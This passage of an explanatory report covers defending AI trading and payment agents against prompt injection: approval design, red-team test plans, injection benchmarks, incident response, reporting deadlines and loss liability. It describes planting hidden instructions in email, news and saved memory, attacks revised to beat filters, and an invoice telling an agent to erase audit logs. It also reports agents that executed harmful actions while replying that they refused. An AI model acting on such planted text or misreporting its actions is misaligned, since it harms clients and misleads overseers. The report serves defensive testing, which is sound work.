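The request has to reach the approver through a channel the agent does not control, such as the push notification Unit 42 recommended. Otherwise a hijacked agent that operates a web browser could press the approval button itself. The approval should cover only the exact order shown. If the agent changes the quantity from 100 shares to 10,000, the software should ask again. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the order should lapse.

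Even a well-designed approval request gives no protection if people approve it without reading it. Good data on how people review agents' trades is scarce, but browser warnings offer a comparison. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million of these warnings. Users of both Chrome and Firefox clicked through less than a quarter of warnings about malicious sites. For warnings about insecure connections, the rate was 70% in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. That difference suggests that design matters, though the browsers' users also differed. An adviser handling a client's money may be more careful than someone trying to open a web page, or may become just as impatient after many requests in a day.

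The number of requests for human review is the easiest thing to control. If 12 agents each place 50 orders a day and a careful review takes 30 seconds, reviewing all 600 takes five hours. If the limits handle all but 1% of the orders, an adviser has six to review and can spend several minutes on each. That rate seems achievable for routine work, since the fixed rules in Zhao and colleagues' tests sent less than 1% of ordinary tool calls to a person.

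For soft blocks, FINRA also suggests that the employee who releases an order record the reason, and that a supervisor later review whether the reasons were good enough. The review comes too late to stop a bad order, but the supervisor can notice an adviser who writes "client request" every time.

Approval is weakest against false news, because the adviser may have read and believed the same story as the agent. It also takes time, which can be expensive in a falling market. The hard limits should therefore still apply after a person approves an order. Otherwise, an adviser who carelessly tapped "approve" on a phone could release a $2 million purchase for an attacker.

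## Testing an agent and responding when it is hijacked

Knight Capital learned that its position limit was not connected to its order router only after the router had run out of control. A firm can find gaps like this more cheaply by attacking its own agent before giving it real money. It also needs a plan for responding if an attack still succeeds.

### A test before live use

The test should cover the whole system that will go live, including the model version, tools, saved notes, limits and approval screens. It should use a simulated brokerage account and invented client records. Testing the model alone is not enough, because how often attacks succeed also depends a good deal on the software around it. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, planted attacks on finance tasks succeeded 40.4% of the time against GPT-5.2 running on OpenAI's agent software, but 26.2% against the same model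 in OpenClaw.

Testers can use the list of everything the agent reads as their test plan. The table shows what they might plant in each source at the hypothetical wealth manager.

| Source | What the testers plant | What they check afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Client email | A request from an unknown sender | Orders, payments and outgoing mail |
| News and filings | Hidden instructions and, separately, a false story | Orders in the stock concerned |
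| Transaction history | An instruction in the message on a $1 transfer | Payee details and the reply to the client |
| Saved notes | An invented client preference | Orders in a later session |
| Price feed | A quote 50% too low | Whether the order check rejects the trade |
| An outside agent | Probing questions during a routine task | Client data in the agent's answers |

Testing the agent's saved notes requires a second session. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that the best-known tests follow an attack through a single task, so they miss instructions that the agent saves and loads later. Testers should therefore end the session, start a new one and give the agent an ordinary job.

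Testers should judge the result by what changed in the account, because an agent's reply can be misleading. In the DTap tests, agents built on OpenAI's and Google's software frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their replies. A tester who read only the refusal would have recorded a successful defense.

Test tasks should include vague requests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user relied on outside text to specify the action. Their attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by a filter called PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and its details, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked. A test made up of requests like "sell 100 shares" would be a poor measure of the risk when an adviser tells the agent to deal with the inbox.

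Testers can check the fixed limits without involving the model. If the cap is $100,000 per order, they can submit an order for $100,001, then two simultaneous orders that together exceed the daily limit. They should also trigger the halt while the agent is trading and time how long it takes to cancel the last open order. They can then use this measured time, instead of a guess, for t, the response time in the loss formula.

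The firm should repeat the test whenever it or a supplier changes the model, a tool, the instructions or a limit. One supplier, Robinhood, added options trading within weeks of launch.

### AgentDojo and its successors

*AgentDojo*, released in 2024, was the standard test for a while. Its banking section simulates an account that the agent operates through 11 tools. It has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

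AgentDojo's creators expected others to add new attacks, but many developers ran only the ones supplied. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 those fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models. Researchers still use AgentDojo, but often alongside newer tests, as in *SecPO* (2026).

AutoDojo keeps AgentDojo's banking tasks but replaces its fixed attacks. A second language model writes an attack, is told only whether it worked, and revises it over six rounds. PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded.

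*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 31 financial scenarios covering lending, insurance, payments, trading and compliance. It contains 856 attacks and 107 legitimate requests, and it judges success by changes in the business records. The average attack success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. Even for Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one of eight techniques worked on 26% of the weaknesses tested. Half of the attacks are jailbreaks, in which the person talking to the agent tries to get it to break its rules, so FinVault is more informative about dishonest customers than about poisoned documents.

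DTap covers poisoned documents better. It includes working copies of services such as PayPal and Robinhood, which testers can reset after each attack. In its finance tasks, the success rate of planted attacks ranged from 7.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had tuned the attacks on a different agent, so an attacker who tuned them directly on one of these might succeed more often.

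A firm can use these results to choose a model, but not to judge whether its own agent is ready, because none of them covers the firm's tools, limits or client records.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the wealth manager's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the testers can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. In general, after n attempts without a success, the bound is approximately

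p ≤ 3 / n

The testers would need 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%. One success in 300 attempts would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The hard part is making the attempts independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 emails sent ten times each, and the agent nearly always treats the same email the same way, the testers learn little more than they would from 30 attempts, and the bound is closer to 10%. If they instead spread 300 different attacks evenly over ten sources, each source gets only 30, so the bound for each source is also closer to 10%.

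The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how much this matters using 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. When the swarm ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted it in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts, although the figure for one of those three models is 99.1% in a separate comparison.

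If each scenario counts as one trial, no successful attacks in 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. But when the attacking swarm ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded against the same defending model in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 with its full budget. The tests excluded Google's protections outside the model and gave the attackers a score after every attempt, so 34% is not a forecast for a working service. The results do show that a firm should repeat its tests when better attacking models appear, even if its own agent hasn't changed.

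Human attackers are worth hiring as well. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that human attackers produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources.

Controls outside the model tend to hold up better in this kind of testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The formula would put an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but it assumes independent attempts, and those of a single attacker that learns as it goes are far from independent. The result also covers only leaked secrets, not bad trades.

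### Threat-led tests of banks

Large financial firms already undergo tests that imitate real attackers. Under DORA, EU supervisors select firms that must run these tests at least every three years on the live systems behind their critical functions. The European Central Bank and national central banks publish a testing method, TIBER-EU, which they revised in 2025 to match DORA. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. A "red team" then spends at least 12 weeks attempting those attacks without most of the firm's defenders knowing about the test. Afterward, the red team and the defenders review what happened, and the firm plans how to fix the weaknesses. The Bank of England has run a similar program, CBEST, since 2014.

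Either test can cover an agent that helps run a critical function, such as payments, like any other system behind that function. Both programs predate these agents, and neither sets a minimum number of injection attempts or a maximum rate at which they may succeed. Whether the red team attacks the agent depends on the scenarios chosen for that firm. A red team that gets in with one poisoned email will usually move on to its next objective, so the test won't measure how often such emails work.

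Three years between tests is also a long time for a system whose model may change several times a year, and a firm as small as the wealth manager is unlikely to be selected. But threat-led tests can show whether staff notice an attack and respond well, which a test in a simulated account cannot.

### Signs of a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent uses valid credentials, so the firm has to recognize it by its behavior. The table lists four signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

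| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual tool | An agent that only writes summaries calls the order tool | The adviser gave it a new job |
| New payee | It prepares a payment to an account the firm has never paid | The client is buying a house |
| Bulk reading | It opens 50 client files in two minutes instead of ten in a day | The adviser is looking for everyone who owns a troubled stock |
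| Unrelated trade | It buys shares after a request for news | The client had left a standing order |

These signs are stronger evidence of a hijack when several appear together, especially soon after the agent has read something from outside. A request that the limits reject is also worth investigating, even though it did no harm. An attacker who doesn't know the limits will probably exceed them, and the rejected request may be the only warning before the attacker sends one that stays just below the cap.

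Investigators need a log of every step to find out what happened. EFR recommends recording each tool call with its inputs and outcome, linking it to the agent and the user, and storing the record in a way that reveals tampering. It also recommends keeping the agent's inputs and changes to its memory. The log should include the model version, the result of each limit check and the name of anyone who approved the action. It should also store the full text of whatever the agent read, not just a link, because an attacker can change a web page after the attack.

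Asking the agent why it made a trade is a poor substitute for checking the log, because the model will write a plausible explanation that may not reflect what influenced the order. An attacker may also target the log. One of EFR's examples is an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to erase the audit records after processing it.

### Why a bad trade can look like an ordinary loss

Stolen money is obviously missing from an account, but losses from an attacker's trades can look like an ordinary fall in share prices. Suppose an account's value typically moves by 1% a day, and an attacker's trades cost it an average of 0.05% a day, or about 12% a year. After n days, chance alone typically shifts the average daily return by 1% / √n. The 0.05% daily loss would not reach twice that amount until n = 1,600, which is more than six years of trading.

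Comparing the account with a similar portfolio would shorten this, because it removes much of the market's movement. Comparing the price of each order with the market price at that moment is quicker still, because an agent that pays $2 for an option worth 10 cents stands out on the first trade. This check won't expose an agent that buys at a fair price shortly before the attacker sells. The best evidence then is the log, which may show that the order followed an email from a stranger rather than a request from the client.

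### The response, in order

Suppose an email hijacks an agent at the wealth manager. The agent buys $25,000 of one large company's shares in each of 16 clients' accounts, which uses up its $400,000 daily cap. It also reads 50 client files. An alert reaches the staff at 10:02 a.m.

Staff should freeze orders before doing anything else. Ordinary software stops the agent's new orders and cancels those still open at the broker, while staff hold any pending payments. If a payment has already gone out, they call the bank immediately to try to recall it. The freeze should also cover any other agent that received the email used in the hijack.

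Next the staff revoke the agent's tokens, including refresh tokens and any it holds for outside services. Revoking the tokens first could leave the firm unable to cancel open orders if one of them is the only token that works with the broker, so the staff need their own login to the broker.

They then preserve the logs, the email and a copy of the agent's memory before anyone restarts or repairs the system. They should also ask suppliers to keep their records, since some suppliers delete them within days.

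The fourth step is to reconcile positions with the broker, since some canceled orders may have been fully or partly filled in the meantime. For every account the agent could reach, staff compare the broker's record with what each client should own, without relying on the agent's notes.

They can decide whether to unwind the trades only after that. US stock exchanges can cancel a clearly erroneous trade, but they generally require a request within 30 minutes, and a purchase near the market price would not qualify. The alternative is to sell, which would lose about $12,000 across all 16 holdings if the price has fallen by 3%. Waiting for the price to recover would put the clients' money at further risk without their consent. Selling a thinly traded stock quickly could push its price down sharply, so selling over several days may be cheaper. Advisory firms commonly reimburse clients for trading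 errors and let them keep any gains.

Before restarting the agent, the staff should clear its poisoned memory. Deleting the email is not enough if the agent has saved a summary of it or passed it to another agent. The safest approach is to restore the notes from before the email arrived and add back later entries only after checking their sources. The staff should then replay the attack on the repaired system and keep the attack in the test set.

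Notification comes last in this list because it depends on what responders learn in the other steps. The deadlines apply even if those steps are unfinished, so someone should start drafting the notices within the first hour.

### Reporting deadlines

| Who must report | To whom | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms, under DORA | Their national or EU supervisor | A major technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
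| US banks | Their main federal regulator | An incident that has materially disrupted the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to | As soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that this has happened |
| US brokers and SEC-registered advisers | Affected customers | Unauthorized access to sensitive customer information, or a reasonable likelihood of it | As soon as practicable, and within 30 days of becoming aware |
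| US banks and brokers | FinCEN, part of the US Treasury | Suspicious transactions above set amounts | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect |

US brokers have no equivalent of the banks' 36-hour rule. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers to notify it immediately of significant cybersecurity incidents, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

In the example, the 50 client files would probably matter more than the $12,000. If the wealth manager is registered with the SEC, it would have to notify those clients unless it investigated and found that the information was unlikely to be used to cause them substantial harm or inconvenience. A US bank might not have to report the hijacking within 36 hours, because one hijacked agent would barely disrupt its operations. The bank rule also defines an incident as actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of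 a system or its information. Leaked files clearly fit that definition, but it is less clear that an unwanted purchase does, since every system worked as designed.

### Whether banks can stop their agents

The Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey mentioned earlier asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. About 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The 72% is the sum of these two figures, not the share of US banks that lack kill switches or procedures for reporting AI failures.

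The 34% is the share of banks that named their kill switch as their weakest area, which may differ from the share that have no kill switch, since some banks in that group may have one and some outside it may not. Wolters Kluwer's press release describes the 34% as saying that such protocols "aren't in place". Its summary of the same survey, *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), refers more accurately to the weakest preparedness.

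IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. In the survey, 42% lacked defined kill switches for AI models that cross preset boundaries, and only 19% monitored their models for behavioral drift in real time. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI products to banks, and the survey focused on credit and risk decisions, so it is only a rough guide to trading agents.

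Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a firm must decide who may switch off an agent before an incident occurs. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that banks need a rehearsed plan that also covers what triggers the shutdown, what replaces the agent, and who tells the regulator and customers. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned that abruptly stopping an AI while it is processing payments can itself cause an incident. He recommends slowing the system, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and finally shutting it down. That sequence makes sense for a model that is gradually getting worse, but if an agent may be following an attacker's orders, the firm should stop trades and payments at once and use the gentler steps when bringing the agent back.

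### Who bears the loss

As described earlier, brokers' terms make customers bear the loss from an agent's bad trade. Finder reports that this applies even to Coinbase Advisor, which is registered as an investment adviser and requires the user to approve each action. A broker would probably have more trouble relying on such terms if it had promised a spending cap and failed to enforce it.

Investor insurance covers only assets that go missing when a broker fails. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation pays up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash, but it wouldn't reimburse a customer whose agent spent $2,000 on worthless shares, because the customer still has the shares.

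Payments have stronger protection. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a consumer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card or password can lose no more than $50 to unauthorized transfers. Slower reporting raises the limit to $500, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. But the rule covers only personal accounts and excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so it would not help with the trade above.

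The hardest case is a payment that an attacker steers through an agent the customer authorized. The official commentary on Regulation E contains a comparison for the bank and another for the customer. Under the shared-access rule mentioned earlier, a customer who gives a relative a bank card is liable if the relative spends more than agreed, and a bank could argue that a hijacked agent is like the relative. But a transfer is unauthorized if a thief obtained the card through fraud, and a customer could argue that the attacker is like the thief, because the attacker used deception to gain control of the payment.

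Neither comparison fits well, because an agent is not a person who chose to overspend and the attacker never held the password. The customer has a stronger case if the agent used a token with stated limits and the bank let through a payment that exceeded them. Giving the agent a password weakens the case, since the bank then has no way of knowing what the customer allowed.

European rules raise a similar problem. EU banks must normally refund an unauthorized payment, meaning one the customer did not consent to, by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. It is uncertain whether this covers a consumer whose agent was deceived instead.

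Businesses have less protection. Under the state laws that govern wire transfers in the US, a bank can generally leave the loss with a business customer if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. If the wealth manager's hijacked agent sent a payment with a valid token, the bank might well meet that standard.

In any of these disputes, the customer will want to show what they told the agent and what it read before it acted. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. But with an outside agent, the text that hijacked it may exist only in the AI provider's records, so the customer should save the conversation before disconnecting the agent.
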